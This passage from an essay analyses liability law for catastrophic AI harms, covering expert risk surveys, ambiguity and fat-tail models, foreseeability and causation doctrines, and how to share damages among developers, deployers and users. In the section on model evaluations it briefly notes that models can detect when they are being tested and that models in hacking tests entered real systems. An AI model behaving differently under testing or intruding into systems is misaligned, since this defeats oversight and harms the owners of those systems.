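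The case for limiting liability is stronger for a small business that uses someone else's AI model. Its owner may have most of their savings in the business and can do little to make the model safer. Limiting what the owner owes would not weaken safety much if the developer remained liable for the rest.

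## What should courts do when nobody knows how large the harm could be?

Courts should award the loss that actually occurred whenever the developer can pay it, because this requires no forecast. For a catastrophe the developer couldn't pay for, experts' estimates differ so widely that no court could set an accurate charge in advance. Lawmakers would do better to require precautions that are worth having under most plausible estimates.

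A court may not know where the threshold lies, how large the loss is beyond it, or how likely the developer's conduct is to cross it. Suppose nobody knows that the payment system in the earlier example stops once a fault hits more than 1,000 firms. If a fault hits 900 firms and payments continue, a court learns that the threshold was higher than 900 but learns nothing about the loss beyond it. If a fault hits 1,500 firms and payments stop, the court learns that the threshold was below 1,500 and can at least estimate the damage.

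The court never observes the probability of a catastrophe, but a catastrophe does provide some evidence about it. Suppose that probabilities of 0.02%, 0.2% and 2% all looked equally plausible before a release. If the catastrophe happens, the chance that 2% was right rises from a third to about 90%. If it doesn't happen, all three remain almost equally plausible, so one safe release is hardly any evidence for the lowest estimate.

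### A 10,000-fold range

The table shows the expected loss for three probabilities and three sizes of catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe | Loss of $0.1 trillion | Loss of $1 trillion | Loss of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | $20 million | $200 million | $2 billion |
| 0.2% | $200 million | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| 2% | $2 billion | $20 billion | $200 billion |

For a developer with $20 billion in assets, the charge ranges from 0.1% of those assets to ten times their value. A $5 billion safeguard that removed the risk would be worth requiring in only three of the nine cases.

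Taking the middle estimate doesn't solve the problem. If all nine cases are equally likely, the average expected loss is $27.4 billion, almost 14 times the middle figure in the table, and the most pessimistic case alone accounts for 81% of that average. A court that averages the experts' figures will therefore mostly follow the most worried expert, whom it would ignore if it picked the middle figure.

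Real estimates vary even more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel of experts in May and June about the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert put it at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and at 1% and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

Medians also hide disagreement between individuals. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. Discussion doesn't necessarily resolve these disagreements. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the risk.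 The worried group put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

Estimates of the risk can also depend on whom a court asks. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people at a public event at Harvard put the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The event's audience had chosen to attend, so its average is a poor guide to public opinion. Selection can also skew expert evidence in a lawsuit, because each side chooses its own experts.

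Experts are closer to agreement about smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert gives a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody took additional measures. Such outcomes could include more than a million deaths or $100 billion of damage. The 18 risks surely overlap, but nobody knows by how much. If each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would range from 10% if they all described the same event to 85% if they were independent.

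None of these surveys estimates the risk from one developer's decision, which is the number a court needs. Suppose, for illustration, that developers make 50 equally dangerous releases by 2030. The panel's 1% would then come to about 0.02% per release. At $10 million per life, the deaths of 800 million people would be a loss of $8 quadrillion, so the expected loss from each release would be $1.6 trillion. With the panel's figure for slow progress, it would be $128 billion, and a developer worth $20 billion couldn't pay either sum.

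### When the odds themselves are unknown

Economists use "ambiguity" to mean uncertainty in which the probabilities are unknown or disputed. Most people dislike it. They would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from an urn with an unknown mix of the two, even if they have no reason to expect more of either colour.

Franzoni (2015), in *Optimal liability design under risk and ambiguity*, adds this dislike to the cost of accidents. In his model, the amount a person would pay to be rid of an uncertain loss L, on top of the average loss, is

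½ρσ²L² + ½θτ²L².

The first term is the ordinary risk premium. It depends on the person's aversion to risk, ρ, and on σ², which equals p(1 − p) when the average estimate of the probability is p. The second term is the ambiguity premium. It depends on the person's aversion to ambiguity, θ, and on τ², the variance of the competing estimates.

Suppose two equally plausible studies put the chance of a loss at 0.1% and 1.9%. The average is 1%, so the variance due to risk (σ²) is 0.0099 and the variance due to ambiguity (τ²) is 0.000081. The ambiguity premium would match the risk premium only if aversion to ambiguity (θ) were 122 times as large as aversion to risk (ρ). Franzoni expects ambiguity to make up by far the larger part of the uncertainty about new technologies. For rare harms, the ambiguity premium would be the larger one only if people were very strongly averse to ambiguity, or if studies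 disagreed by much more than a factor of 19.

In Franzoni's model, a court should demand more care when the science is unsettled only if more care also narrows the disagreement. In one of his illustrations, two models of a chemical's effects have different safety thresholds, and a similar disagreement can arise with software. Suppose a fault has a 1% chance of occurring and always spreads as far as the developer's staged release allows. Experts are evenly divided on whether payments would stop once it reached 800 firms or 1,200.

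| Most firms a fault can reach | Chance of a stoppage if the threshold is 800 | Chance if the threshold is 1,200 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 700 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Lowering the limit from 1,300 to 1,000 firms halves the average risk but creates disagreement about whether the system is safe. Lowering it again to 700 removes both the risk and the disagreement. Aversion to ambiguity is therefore a reason to value the first reduction slightly less and the second more. A limit that is low enough under every serious estimate has a benefit beyond the reduction in average risk.

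The choice between strict liability and negligence depends on who can bear the uncertainty more easily. In Franzoni's model, strict liability is better if the developer is less averse to uncertainty than the victims, or can estimate the probability of harm more precisely. Both seem likely for a large AI developer. But negligence has an advantage when one failure hurts very many people, and it keeps that advantage when the probability of harm is ambiguous, according to Franzoni's *Liability law and uncertainty spreading* (2015) and *Liability law under scientific uncertainty* (2017). As with ordinary risk, the developer's much greater wealth is a reason to give that advantage less weight.

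*Ambiguity and Accident Law* (2017) is more favourable to negligence and would combine it with punitive damages. The legal scholar Joshua Teitelbaum argues that a firm's fears about unknown odds distort its choice less under negligence, because it only has to decide whether to meet a fixed standard. Franzoni treats such fears as a reasonable response to poor evidence, and so rejects the premise that they are a mistake.

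These models mostly leave out uncertainty about the size of the harm. Franzoni assumes that everyone knows how large the loss would be and that their estimates of its probability are right on average. Mondello's *Ambiguous Beliefs on Damages and Civil Liability Theories* (2013) does study ambiguity about the cost of a major accident. He finds that if the court agrees with the regulator, injurers take the same care under both rules, but never the ideal amount.

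*Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree* (Franzoni 2024) drops the assumption that estimates are right on average. Suppose a developer puts the chance of an accident at 0.02% and its potential victims put it at 0.2%. If the developer promises to pay the victims $1 million after an accident, it expects the promise to cost $200, while the victims value it at $2,000. Both sides gain from the promise, so Franzoni recommends strict liability, with damages larger than the harm. If the developer is more pessimistic than the victims, he recommends negligence, with a standard of care based on the victims' estimate.

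The Forecasting Research Institute found that the general public puts the chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 at 35%, well below the experts' 62%. If developers think like the experts, negligence would be the better rule under Franzoni's model, with the standard of care based on the beliefs of the less worried public. That would be a bad result if the developer is more worried because it has seen test results that the public hasn't. Franzoni's argument applies to people who disagree about the same evidence, and courts should not use it to excuse a developer that has better evidence.

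### Could the expected loss be infinite?

The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner defined a catastrophe as a very unlikely harm "so great and sudden as to seem discontinuous" with what came before. Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) quotes this definition and argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can break down for such harms.

Weitzman starts with a quantity that follows a bell curve, under which extreme outcomes are very rare. If we don't know how wide the curve is, we have to estimate its width from a limited number of observations. Allowing for the chance that it is wider than it looks makes extreme outcomes much more likely and gives the distribution a fat tail. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number of them eliminates the fat tail.

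Weitzman then assumes that an extra dollar becomes enormously valuable as people approach destitution. As the disaster gets worse, that value rises faster than the probability falls. So there is no limit to how much society should give up now to have slightly more in the worst futures. He calls this result the dismal theorem.

An analyst can make the expected loss finite by assuming a maximum loss, but the result then depends on the maximum chosen. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion loss, and each tenfold increase in the loss makes it only five times as rare. Counting losses up to $1 trillion gives an expected loss of $150 million. Raising the maximum to $10 trillion gives $310 million, and raising it to $100 trillion gives $630 million. Two experts who agreed on every probability could therefore produce estimates that differ by a factor of about four because they chose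 different maximums.

In the main reply, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) points out that a fat tail alone does not make the expected loss infinite. The harm of losing everything must also have no limit, and either the tail must be very fat or people must be very averse to risk. In his simplified version, the chance of being left with a very small income c is proportional to c^k, and α measures aversion to risk. Expected welfare is finite if k + 2 − α is greater than zero. For example, it is finite when k is 1.5 and α is 2.5, but not when k is 1 and α is 3.5.

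Nordhaus also thinks it is unrealistic to treat destitution as infinitely bad. If it were, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how unlikely it was to hit the Earth. He found that the tail of historical collapses in consumption was not fat enough to produce Weitzman's result. That finding is less reassuring for a technology that has no comparable record.

Nordhaus's most useful point for courts is that a decision may not depend on the worst outcomes even when the total expected loss does. Suppose a safeguard stops failures that would cost up to $100 billion and does nothing about larger ones. In the example above, it would prevent $70 million of expected loss whatever maximum loss the experts assume. If it cost $50 million, a court could require it without deciding how bad a catastrophe might be. For a safeguard that also works against the largest failures, experts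 should show how its value changes as they raise the maximum loss. The court can use the value if it soon levels off, but no single figure deserves much trust if the value keeps doubling.

### Doctrines for unexpected harm

Courts have long handled unexpectedly large harm without estimating its probability. They usually ask whether the defendant should have foreseen the general kind of harm and, if so, make the defendant pay for its full extent.

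In *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock* (1961), known as *The Wagon Mound*, a ship's crew carelessly spilled oil in Sydney Harbour, and the oil caught fire and burned a wharf. The court accepted that nobody could reasonably have expected the oil to burn on water, so it held that the ship's charterer was not liable for the fire. Under this rule, an AI developer's liability depends heavily on how broadly a court describes the harm. A developer who should have foreseen "financial loss from faulty software" could be liable for the collapse of a national payment system, because the collapse is a larger example of that loss. The developer has a better defence if the court treats the collapse itself as the harm that had to be foreseeable, but that defence weakens as experts warn about such failures. The Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters who expected a major AI-driven harm event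 most often pointed to AI errors in critical infrastructure and to cyberattacks.

If the kind of harm was foreseeable, a defendant is usually liable for its full extent, however large. In *Vosburg v. Putney* (1891), a Wisconsin schoolboy lightly kicked a classmate's shin. The classmate had an earlier injury and permanently lost the use of his leg, and the court held the boy who kicked him liable for the entire loss. Lawyers call this the eggshell-skull rule. It suits threshold harm because a small act can do enormous damage to something already close to breaking. But courts developed the rule for bodily injuries and might not extend it to a fragile network of banks.

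The closest precedent for a threshold case is *Petition of Kinsman Transit Co.* (1964). One winter night in 1959, a badly moored ship broke loose on the Buffalo River and struck another ship. Both drifted into a drawbridge that the city's workers had failed to raise in time. The wreckage and ice dammed the river, which flooded property for miles upstream. A federal appeals court held the defendants liable for the flooding despite its surprising extent, because damage of that general kind is a foreseeable risk of handling a ship carelessly on a river.

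Four years later, the same court denied recovery for another loss from the same accident. Grain companies had spent extra money because the blocked river trapped a ship carrying their wheat. The court held that this loss was too remote to meet the requirement of proximate cause. Applied to the payment system, the two *Kinsman* decisions suggest that firms with damaged computers or data could recover even an unexpectedly large loss, while shops that only lost a week's sales could not.

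A developer may also argue that nobody could have known about the risk. Franzoni cites *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984) for the principle that liability commonly requires a foreseeable risk. In that case, an antibiotic had discoloured a child's teeth, and New Jersey's highest court required the manufacturer to prove that the necessary information had not been available. The European Union's new product liability rules contain a similar defence, based on the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the producer controlled the product. That period can continue long after release if an AI model runs on the developer's own computers.

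This defence should fail if the developer knew that a threshold probably existed but not where it was. A driver on an unlit mountain road who doesn't know where the cliff begins has a reason to slow down. The defence is stronger if nobody had reason to suspect a threshold at all. Excluding such losses, as Nell and Richter suggest, leaves victims to bear them but does little to weaken incentives, since a developer can't respond to a danger that nobody could imagine.

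### Judging a risk after the disaster

After a catastrophe, people tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in 1995 with an invented case much like *Kinsman*, in which a city had to decide whether to pay for a bridge operator in winter. Among people who considered the decision in advance, 24% thought the city should pay for the operator. Among those who learned that a flood had followed, 57% found the city negligent for not doing so. A judge's warning about hindsight made no clear difference.

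Some of that gap could be reasonable, because a disaster is evidence that the risk was high. But negligence depends on what the defendant should have known at the time. Hindsight bias is likely to be especially strong for threshold harm. An engineer sees a series of small faults and no obvious limit before the payment system stops, but the limit looks obvious afterwards on a diagram of how the banks depended on one another.

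Under strict liability, jurors don't have to judge the decision, so this bias can't affect whether they find the defendant liable. It can still affect near-miss damages if jurors set them, because they must estimate how likely a catastrophe was. They might instead err in the other direction and take the system's harmless failure as proof that it was never very dangerous.

### Four ways to set the sum

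A court could award the actual loss. Suppose a failure is equally likely to cost $1 billion or $9 billion, and the developer can pay either. A developer that can't tell which will happen expects to pay $5 billion per failure, so it takes the right amount of care without the court having to estimate a probability.

The court could instead award $5 billion in both cases, the loss a reasonable person would have estimated beforehand. This gives the developer the same incentive and makes its liability more predictable. But victims of the larger failure would recover only 56% of their losses. And if the developer knows, but the court doesn't, that one design leads to $9 billion failures and another to $1 billion failures, a uniform award gives the developer no reason to prefer the safer design. The award would also leave out the harm from crossing any threshold that was missing from the estimate.

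Legislatures could set damages in advance, as American workers' compensation laws do for many injuries. Juries would then not have to estimate the size of a catastrophe, but a simple schedule can miss a sudden jump in harm. If the developer owed $1 million for each firm hit, a fault that reached 1,500 firms and did $51.5 billion of damage would cost it only $1.5 billion. The schedule could add $50 billion once 1,000 firms are hit, but this would work only if lawmakers had correctly identified where the harm jumps.

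A rising schedule can avoid that problem. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 500 and 1,500 firms. Each additional firm in that range adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of the $50 billion loss, or $50 million in expected losses. If the developer owes $1 million per firm for the first 500 and $51 million for each firm after that, it pays for the added risk even though nobody knows where the threshold is. However, a fault that hit 900 firms would cost the developer $20.9 billion even if payments never stopped. American courts would apply the constitutional limits on punitive awards to the $20 billion beyond the actual damage, so lawmakers would probably have to impose it as a civil penalty.

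The last option is to choose a rule that works reasonably well whichever estimate is right. Hanson proposed his checklist of danger signs for this reason. In *Foom Liability*, he writes that he doesn't want policy to depend on anyone's estimate of the risk, including his own.

Suppose a $1 billion safeguard would remove 90% of a catastrophic risk, and blocking the release would cost society $30 billion in lost benefits. The table gives the total cost to society for the lowest, middle and highest expected losses from the earlier table.

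| Decision | If the expected loss is $20 million | If it is $2 billion | If it is $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without the safeguard | $0.02 billion | $2 billion | $200 billion |
| Require the safeguard | $1 billion | $1.2 billion | $21 billion |
| Block the release | $30 billion | $30 billion | $30 billion |

Requiring the safeguard is at most about $1 billion worse than the best choice. Releasing without it could be $179 billion worse, and blocking the release could be $30 billion worse. Lawmakers could therefore agree to require the safeguard even if their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 10,000.

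They would still need some estimates. If they also took seriously an expected loss of $2 trillion, the safeguard would leave a cost of $201 billion in that case, and blocking the release would be safer. Someone therefore has to decide which estimates are too extreme to count. Hanson's formula has a similar weakness, since lawmakers would have to choose the numbers in it. But it is much easier to place a risk within a wide range than to put a price on it.

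### Could model evaluations supply the numbers?

Model evaluations, which test what an AI system can do and how it behaves, can help courts estimate how large the harm could be. They are best at showing what a developer knew. If a model broke into a bank's systems in a realistic test, its developer could hardly claim later that nobody had foreseen such an attack.

Evaluations are less useful for measuring small probabilities. If 15,000 independent tests produce no failures, a statistician can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.02%. But hundreds of variations on the same test are not independent, and models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Self-driving cars present a similar problem. Franzoni cites a RAND estimate that proving their safety on the road could take billions of miles, or hundreds of years at the pace of testing at the time. AI developers can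 run tests much faster, but only in situations that somebody has thought of.

A court also cannot infer the chance of a catastrophe from a failure rate per test alone. In the tests that Anthropic reviewed, its models entered real systems in about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a billion runs would produce roughly 43,000 intrusions. The rate should be much lower in ordinary use, since these were tests of hacking, but a court would still need to know how many intrusions could grow into something worse.

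How large the harm could be depends largely on conditions outside the model. No test of an AI system can show how many banks rely on it or whether their backups work. Financial regulators could investigate this with stress tests in which many banks simulate losing the same provider on the same day. These tests could narrow estimates of the threshold and the size of the loss, while evaluations of the AI system could narrow estimates of the chance of a failure.

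A statute could require developers to file their risk estimates, and the evidence behind them, before each major release. A jury would then have a record written before the disaster, which should limit hindsight bias more than a judge's warning would. Developers would be tempted to file low numbers, but lawmakers could discourage this by making a developer owe larger damages for a failure if it had filed a lower probability. A developer that believed its low estimate would expect the extra damages to cost it little. The larger damages would discourage low filings only up to the amount the developer could pay.

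## Who should pay when several parties together push damage past a threshold?

Careless parties that together push damage past a threshold should usually be jointly and severally liable, so that victims can collect the whole loss from any of them that can pay. If courts set the standard of care correctly, this rule also gives each party enough reason to meet it. If the loss is instead split into fixed shares, a firm that expects to pay a third of it has too little reason to prevent it, though the split may look fairer to the defendants.

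### Three polluters, then a fourth

Suppose three firms each release one unit of pollutant into a river. Two units do no harm, but three ruin the river and cause a $90 million loss. Each release passes the but-for test, since the other two alone would have left the river unharmed. Each firm has therefore caused the entire $90 million loss, not just a third of it.

Now a fourth firm releases a unit too. Each firm can truthfully say that the other three would have ruined the river anyway, so under the but-for test no firm caused the loss. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, observe that applying the test strictly to such cases gives results that violate common sense.

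Courts have several ways around this. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, courts usually treat both as causes. This exception for multiple sufficient causes doesn't quite fit the river example, because no firm's unit was enough by itself.

British courts sometimes ask only whether the defendant made a material contribution to the harm. Plan B, a British climate-litigation charity, cites *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956). The House of Lords held that a worker who developed a lung disease from the air he breathed could win by showing that his employer's breach had materially contributed to it, even if other causes contributed more. A contribution is material if it is more than trivial, so a firm that released a quarter of the pollutant would easily qualify.

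Under a more exact test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Lawyers call this the NESS test, and *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) uses it as a basis for assigning responsibility for AI systems. The units from the first of the four firms and any two others are enough to ruin the river, but would not be without the first firm's unit. The first firm is therefore a cause, and the same reasoning applies to the other three.

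These tests can give different results for small contributors. Suppose a fifth firm released a tenth of a unit. Every set of releases that reaches three units would still reach it without that tenth, so the fifth firm is not a cause under the NESS test, at least if the court treats each release as a single act. But the firm released 2.4% of the pollutant, and a court might consider that material.

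The order in which the parties act also matters. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018) discusses two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it a moment before Billy's would have, so only her throw is a cause. Likewise, a firm that releases its pollution after the river is dead did not kill it. If several AI faults hit a payment system on the same morning, a court would need reliable records to know which came before the stoppage.

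### A third of the bill

Suppose any of the three original firms could keep its unit out of the river with a $50 million filter. One filter would prevent a $90 million loss, so somebody should buy it. But if the firms share the loss equally, the buyer saves itself only $30 million, so nobody buys one.

The firms could agree to split the cost, at about $16.7 million each, and all three would be better off. Three neighbours on a river might reach such an agreement, but developers whose products happen to depend on the same payment system may not know they share a problem.

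Making each firm liable for the full $90 million would help, since any firm would rather spend $50 million than owe $90 million. Yet each would still prefer that another firm bought the filter, so someone still has to decide which firm is responsible for buying it. If the firms decide separately and none has a reason to expect another to act first, each buys with a probability of about 25%, the point at which buying and waiting cost the same on average. There is then about a 41% chance that no firm buys the filter and the river dies.

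The table shows what each firm would owe under five rules. In the last column, two of the three original firms are bankrupt.

| Rule | Three firms, each owes | Four firms, each owes | Victims receive if only one of three can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability, equal fault | $30 million | $22.5 million | $30 million |
| Joint and several liability, equal contribution | $30 million | $22.5 million | $90 million |
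| Full liability for each firm | $90 million | $90 million | $90 million |
| Liability for marginal damage | $90 million | $0 | $90 million |
| Average marginal contribution | $30 million | $22.5 million | $30 million |

Proportionate liability limits each defendant to paying its own share of the damages. Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect the full amount from one defendant, which can then try to recover the others' shares. If every defendant can pay, each ends up paying its own share under either rule.

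Full liability for each firm would collect $270 million for a $90 million loss, so the excess would have to go to somebody other than the victims. It can also produce too much caution. With four firms, saving the river takes two filters, which cost $100 million and prevent only $90 million of damage, but two firms would buy them to avoid owing $90 million each. Charging each firm for its marginal damage, the extra damage its own release caused, avoids this waste but fails in the same cases as the but-for test. With four firms, no single release changes the outcome, so nobody owes anything, even if filters cost $1 million.

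### Sharing by average contribution

Chockler and Halpern define a party's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party's act. Each of the three firms scores 1. With four firms, one other firm would have to hold back first, so each scores 1/2. These scores fit the intuition that each party is less responsible when more parties join in, but they can't serve as shares of a bill because they add up to 3 in one case and 2 in the other.

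The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, produces shares that add up to the total damage. Each firm's share is the average amount of damage it adds across every possible order in which the firms could act. With three equal firms, whichever acts last adds all $90 million. Each firm is last in a third of the orders, so each pays $30 million.

The formula is more useful when the firms differ. Suppose firm A releases two units while B and C release one each.

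| Order | Firm that takes the total to three units |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

Firm A crosses the threshold in four of the six possible orders, so it pays $60 million, while B and C pay $15 million each. If the loss were divided by volume, A would pay only $45 million. The difference could decide whether A buys a $50 million filter, which alone would save the river.

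Napel and Welter (2022), in *Responsibility for Cartel Damages*, argue that the Shapley value is the best way for members of a price-fixing cartel to divide the compensation they owe. This rule follows from a few reasonable conditions, including that firms with identical effects on the harm should pay the same. Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to share joint liability*, add weights to the Shapley value so that a court can also consider how badly each party behaved.

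A fair division must still add up to $90 million, so three equal firms can't each face more than $30 million. One remedy is to multiply the shares. Charreire and Langlais (2020), in *Should environment be a concern for competition policy*, model competing firms that jointly cause an indivisible harm, which rises faster than their total output. They find that strict liability with equal shares and the right damages multiplier is better than either negligence or dividing the loss by market share, as a California court did in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). In the river case, a multiplier of three would turn each $30 million share into $90 million. American courts might well treat the extra money as punitive damages, which the Constitution limits.

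### Why negligence changes the answer

The weakness of equal shares largely disappears under negligence if liability is joint and several. In *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (1989), Kornhauser and Revesz argued that several rules courts use to divide damages are inefficient. They restated the main result in *Joint Tortfeasors* (1998), using an example in which two firms, Row and Column, dump waste in the same landfill and each additional unit of waste does more damage than the last.

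Suppose two firms dump waste. A total of W units does W² million dollars of damage, and dumping x units is worth 60x − x²/2 million dollars to a firm. Society does best when each firm dumps 12 units, and the court adopts that as the standard of care. A firm that dumps more owes the damage it would have prevented by dumping only 12 units.

Row dumps 12 units of waste, and Column considers dumping 15 instead of 12. The extra three units are worth $139.5 million to Column but raise the damage by $153 million, from $576 million to $729 million. Under joint and several liability, Column owes the whole increase, because Row has done nothing wrong and owes nothing. Column would therefore lose $13.5 million by dumping the extra units. Under proportionate liability, Column owes only 15/27 of the increase, or $85 million, so it dumps them, and the victims bear the other $68 million.

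If both firms were careless, together they would owe the full increase in damage. When the standard is right, that increase is larger than their combined gain from carelessness, so at least one of them would do better by complying. Compliance by both firms is therefore the only stable outcome.

This argument does not depend on the shape of the damage curve, so it also covers a sudden jump. Suppose a court requires one of the three river firms to install the filter, and the other two have met their own standards. The first firm would owe $90 million if it failed to install the filter, so it will spend the $50 million to do so. Negligence also settles which firm should act, provided the court knows which one to pick and announces its choice early enough.

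Kornhauser and Revesz report essentially the same results when a careless firm is liable for all the damage, including what would have happened anyway. In the landfill example, though, Column's proportionate share of the full $729 million would be $405 million, more than enough to keep it careful. A large jump in liability when a firm falls below the standard of care can make up for the weakness of proportionate shares.

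According to *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, the NESS test and the Shapley value both give injurers the right incentives, essentially because victims receive full compensation. That is consistent with the river case if only careless firms share the bill, because a firm that is careless when all the others are careful then pays the whole bill.

Strict liability works less well here. When both landfill firms can pay, it makes no difference whether their liability is joint. Each pays in proportion to its waste and dumps 15 units, so damage rises to $900 million. Another unit from Column would then add about $60 million of damage but only $45 million to Column's own bill, because Row pays the rest. The usual argument for strict liability depends on each firm paying for all the harm it adds, which neither firm does here.

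### When some of them can't pay

Joint and several liability moves the risk that a defendant is bankrupt from victims to the other defendants. Sometimes this improves safety as well as compensation. If two of the three river firms are bankrupt, the third expects to owe $90 million, so it buys the filter that it would not have bought if all three were solvent.

Joint and several liability can also backfire. Suppose Row has no money, and Column can spend $10 million on a precaution that reduces total damage from $100 million to $60 million and Column's own share from $50 million to $20 million. If Column has $55 million, joint and several liability gives it no reason to take the precaution, because it would go bankrupt either way. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect, since one firm's insolvency leads another to behave as if it were insolvent too. Under proportionate liability,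 the precaution would reduce what Column owes by $30 million. If Column had $150 million, joint and several liability would give it the stronger incentive, because the precaution would reduce what it owes by $40 million.

So neither rule is always better for safety when defendants can't pay all they owe. The domino effect is a particular danger with threshold harm, because the jump in damage can make the joint liability far larger than a small defendant could pay.

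The United States has moved partly away from joint and several liability. *Economic Analysis of Liability Apportionment Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (Jacob and Lovat, 2016) explains that environmental claims grew unexpectedly large in the 1980s, insurers stopped covering them, and banks became reluctant to lend to hazardous industries. Many states then restricted the rule, but the federal law on cleaning up hazardous waste sites still uses it.

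Joint liability also affects how much victims can expect to win in court and whether they settle. Suppose victims with a $100 million claim have an even chance of beating each of two developers. If the outcomes are independent, the victims can expect $75 million under joint and several liability, because one win is enough, but only $50 million under proportionate liability. Kornhauser and Revesz find that joint liability discourages settlement when the outcomes are independent. If both cases depend on the same question, such as whether the combined faults stopped the payment system, the victims will win both or lose both. Joint liability then encourages settlement as long as litigation costs are low.

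### Developers that never met

The same problem arises with the payment system that stops once faults hit more than 1,000 firms. Suppose three developers' separate faults each hit 400 different firms on the same day. The total loss is $51.2 billion, including $50 billion from the stoppage, and each fault is a but-for cause of the stoppage. If a fourth developer's fault hits another 400 firms, none of the four faults is a but-for cause, because the other three would still have stopped the system. It would be absurd if the fourth fault freed the first three developers from liability, so a statute on AI harm should state that the but-for test does not apply to such cases.

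Suppose the three developers are equally careless, but one has $60 billion and the other two have $1 billion each. Each developer's share of the damage is about $17.1 billion. Under proportionate liability, victims of the stoppage and the faults would collect about $19.1 billion in total. Under joint and several liability, they would recover all their losses, and the richest developer would pay $49.2 billion. That developer could fairly complain that it made only a third of the mistakes, but proportionate liability would leave victims, who made none of them, with $32.1 billion in uncompensated losses.

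Joint and several liability doesn't widen the kinds of loss victims can claim, so much of the loss from the stoppage might still go uncompensated because it is pure economic loss.

### Developer, deployer and user

Most AI products involve several parties. A developer trains the model, a deployer builds it into a product, and a user gives it instructions. If one of them goes bankrupt, the others may have to help pay, as carmakers around the world did for recalls of defective airbags after their supplier, Takata, filed for bankruptcy.

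Jacob and Lovat study a technology supplier and an industrial operator, neither of which can pay for an accident alone. Their method can be applied to a $30 billion loss caused by a developer with $20 billion and a deployer with $15 billion. The developer has to pay at least $15 billion, because the deployer can't pay more than the other $15 billion. For the same reason, the deployer has to pay at least $10 billion. The law can only determine who pays the remaining $5 billion. In the model, the operator takes too little care however the law divides that sum, because it never faces the whole loss.

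The right division of liability also depends on the market. A supplier with little competition can charge more for a safer product, because the product lowers the operator's expected damages. Under perfect competition, the supplier can't raise its price, so it needs more liability to give it a reason to make the product safer. Nguyen and colleagues point out that developers and large deployers can write their own division into a contract. A small business that buys access on standard terms has less power to negotiate.

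Some losses may be nobody's fault in the ordinary sense. Tibebu and Shemtaga model groups of people and AI agents that influence one another in a loop. They prove that once the agents are autonomous enough, no way of assigning responsibility to individual parties can satisfy four conditions together. Two of these are that nobody bears more responsibility than they could foresee and that all of the responsibility is assigned. The theorem applies only to a particular kind of model, but the conflict between these two conditions is familiar from negligence law, which keeps the foresight limit and leaves the remaining loss with the victim, whereas strict liability drops the limit.

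### Losses that cascade

When a failure passes down a chain, charging everything to the first party to fail can be extremely wasteful, even though it seems natural. Gudmundsson, Hougaard and Sethuraman (2024) prove this in *Managing cascading disruptions through optimal liability assignment*.

In their model, each firm in a chain spends money to reduce its chance of failure. If one fails, every later firm fails too. The developer's failure costs the deployer $10 million, the deployer's failure costs the user $20 million, and the user's failure costs its customers $60 million. If the developer fails first, the total loss is therefore $90 million.

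But preventing the developer's failure would not save $90 million on average, because the deployer or the user might have failed anyway. Suppose that with sensible precautions the deployer succeeds 90% of the time and the user 80%. The developer's liability should equal the loss that its success would have avoided on average:

10 + 0.9 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 60 = $71.2 million.

In general, the firm that fails first should pay the loss that immediately follows, plus each later loss multiplied by the chance that the chain would have held that far. The firms further along pay the rest. Several ways of dividing the rest preserve the right incentives. The one that Gudmundsson and colleagues favour gives these results.

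| First to fail | Developer pays | Deployer pays | User pays | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $71.2 million | $6.8 million | $12 million | $90 million |
| Deployer | $0 | $68 million | $12 million | $80 million |
| User | $0 | $0 | $60 million | $60 million |

If the first firm to fail pays for everything, early firms spend too much on prevention. That makes it more likely that a later firm will be the first to fail and have to pay, so later firms overspend too. In the extreme case, the only large loss is at the end of the chain, and each firm can make itself reliable only by spending nearly as much as that loss. Ten firms might then spend a total of almost $1 billion to prevent a $100 million loss. Charging each firm only for the loss to the next firm in the chain can be just as wasteful, because early firms then do too little.

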